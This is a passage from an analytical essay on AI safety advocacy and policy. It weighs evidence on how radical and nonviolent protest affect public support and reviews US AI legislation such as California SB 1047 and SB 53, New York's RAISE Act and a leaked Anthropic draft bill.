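In their 2022 study, *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had 2,772 people read about imaginary animal rights or climate groups in two online experiments. When one group used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, people supported its moderate counterpart more, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect when the group's tactics were moderate. The second result weakens one of Holly Elmore's arguments for demanding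 a pause, that it makes smaller proposals look reasonable, though the experiments measured support for groups, not particular laws.

Evidence from real protests is mixed but mostly encouraging for moderates. When the British group Just Stop Oil blocked a major motorway in November 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. A United Nations climate conference held at the same time may explain part of the rise, but people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports no drop in support for climate policies in three surveys of about 2,000 people each around earlier Just Stop Oil protests.

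*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomized trial, which separates the effect of protests from other events more cleanly. The trial used 100 mainstream British news articles about disruptive environmental protests, chosen at random but favoring those with more readers. It compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not. Readers gave the environment more weight as an issue, and the other effects were mixed but mainly positive. The trial measured attitudes immediately after reading, so it can't show how long the effects lasted.

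Violent and nonviolent protests can have opposite effects on voters. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. He estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to decide that year's election.

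AI campaigners have already had to respond to violence. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about AI and extinction, and who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned it and all violence. Some people outside the AI safety movement celebrated the attack online.

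Support for safety rules was still very high in September, so the attack probably did no large or lasting damage to public opinion. But moderates benefit from a contrast only if people can tell the groups apart, and few voters could name even one AI safety organization. Nearly all of this research measures the public's reaction, so it provides little evidence about Leicht's greater worry, that officials might stop meeting experts they associate with protesters.

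### The legislative record

In the United States, the best-known AI bills have mostly done no better than obscure ones, which counts against the idea that public attention helps pass AI laws. The attention ratings in this table are rough judgments, because no poll measured how closely voters followed all of these fights.

| Measure | Attention | Main provisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** (2024) | High for a state bill | Safety plans, audits, the ability to shut a model down | Passed, then vetoed |
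| **Federal ban on state AI laws** (2025) | Low in the House, higher in the Senate | Ten years without most state AI rules, in the House version | Passed the House; Senate removed it 99–1 |
| **California SB 53** (2025) | Moderate | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Enacted |
| **New York RAISE Act** (2025) | Moderate | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted in a weaker form |
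| **Illinois SB 315** (2026) | Low | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Enacted |
| **Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill** (2026) | High | A moratorium on building data centers | Not passed |
| **Anthropic's federal draft** (2026) | Low until it leaked | Outside evaluation, limited power to block a model | Under revision |

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. Hollywood actors and Elon Musk supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress opposed it. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. Exactly one year later, he signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and which left out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement.

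The AI bills that drew the most attention were also the most demanding, so their failure doesn't show that attention makes bills fail. Companies fought SB 1047 harder because it could have cost them more, and the fight made it famous. A data center moratorium would have struggled in a Republican Congress even if nobody outside Washington had heard of it. Researchers would have to compare equally demanding bills to separate the effect of attention from that of strictness, and there are too few such bills so far.

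A bill also has to pass several stages, such as committees, floor votes and the governor's signature. If it has a 70% chance at each of five stages, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If public pressure raises the chance at each stage to 80%, the overall chance nearly doubles to about 33%, though about two out of three such bills would still fail.

### Blocking and building

Opponents of a bill need to win at only one of those stages, so attention should help them more. For example, in May 2025 the House passed a very long budget bill by a single vote, and a small part of it was a federal ban on state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. Over the next few weeks, state attorneys general, child safety groups, musicians and 17 Republican governors objected, and the Senate removed the ban on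 July 1.

The ban advanced while few people were watching and failed after it drew attention, which fits Culpepper's theory. But most of the pressure came from organized groups and state officials, not ordinary voters. Senators also had an unusual reason to agree, since many of them dislike federal interference with their states on any subject.

The victory was also incomplete, because defenders of state AI laws have to defeat each new attempt to block them. Supporters of a ban on these laws tried to add one to the annual defense bill later that year and failed again. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many of them.

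Anthropic's draft bill met a similar reaction in October 2026. The company circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and evaluators would have needed no license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

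The requirement to go to court has a reasonable purpose, as it would prevent another order like the one against Fable. But it took a leak for the public to learn that a frontier developer was writing rules for itself. If the leak leads to better wording, public attention will have improved a technical draft, which is less likely to happen if Leicht's argument is right.

Public attention can sometimes help build a law too. The founder's essay cites Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online, and her father campaigned publicly for years. Ministers had also been planning some regulation for other reasons. Parliament eventually gave the regulator Ofcom broad authority over online platforms, and Ofcom now writes detailed codes without asking Parliament for a new law each time. The author admits that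 the step from child safety to frontier AI is the least proven part of the argument.

### What stood behind the quiet laws

SB 53 looks like a success for quiet drafting. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the problem. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and legislators wrote much of it into SB 53 with few voters following the process.

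The experts did the drafting in relative quiet, but they got the assignment because of the earlier, louder fight over the vetoed bill. Newsom needed to offer that bill's supporters something, and companies had a reason to accept a milder law because they knew legislators were willing to pass a stricter one. Another loud fight ended with the Senate voting against the federal ban, which removed a serious threat to SB 53 two months before California's legislature passed it.

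It is less clear whether *public* pressure was responsible. Polls showed that Californians liked the idea of SB 1047, but a senator, a few advocacy groups and some well-known supporters pushed it through the legislature. This looks more like the organized expert lobbying Leicht prefers than a mass movement. The governor may also have acted because he accepted the case for some regulation.

New York's law shows how a bill can be weakened quietly after a public vote. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, and brought the law close to California's. The changes all went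 in the direction the industry wanted, though there was a good argument for giving companies similar rules in both states.

A requirement from a prominent bill that failed can later pass with much less national attention, as independent audits did in Illinois. Audits had been one of the contested parts of SB 1047. Two years later, Illinois became the first state to require them annually for large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Companies may have objected less because the idea had become familiar, or because they already used outside testers.

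### When AI becomes a party issue

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI policy yet. In July, 22% of Americans agreed with Democrats on the issue, 23% with Republicans and 51% with neither, according to Daniller and colleagues. The share answering "neither" was by far the largest among the 12 subjects they asked about. Concern about AI's environmental effects has grown over the past year, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes it as an area of agreement between the parties.

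There are signs of a partisan split, however. Ortutay and Sanders report that about three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and the best-known bills for a moratorium or a ban come from the left. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states that passed frontier safety laws, and a Republican administration is trying to override such laws. A gap in how much the parties care about AI would be weaker evidence, since Saad found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did this year.

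Climate policy is the usual warning that once voters treat a cause as belonging to one party, politicians in the other can oppose it to show loyalty. By contrast, political narratives made people less extreme in an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, but respondents in an experiment do not hear their own party's leaders repeat a position for years.

Polarization would be especially damaging to a treaty. A party with 53 senators needs seven votes from the other party to overcome a filibuster against an ordinary bill, but 14 to approve a treaty if every senator votes. Campaigners for a pause therefore need Republican support more than campaigners for a state reporting law do, so relying on left-wing allies is riskier for them.

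Staying quiet would not protect AI policy from party conflict either. Few voters had heard of Biden's reporting requirement, yet Trump revoked it on his first day in office. A rule that depends on the president needs support in both parties to survive a change of administration.
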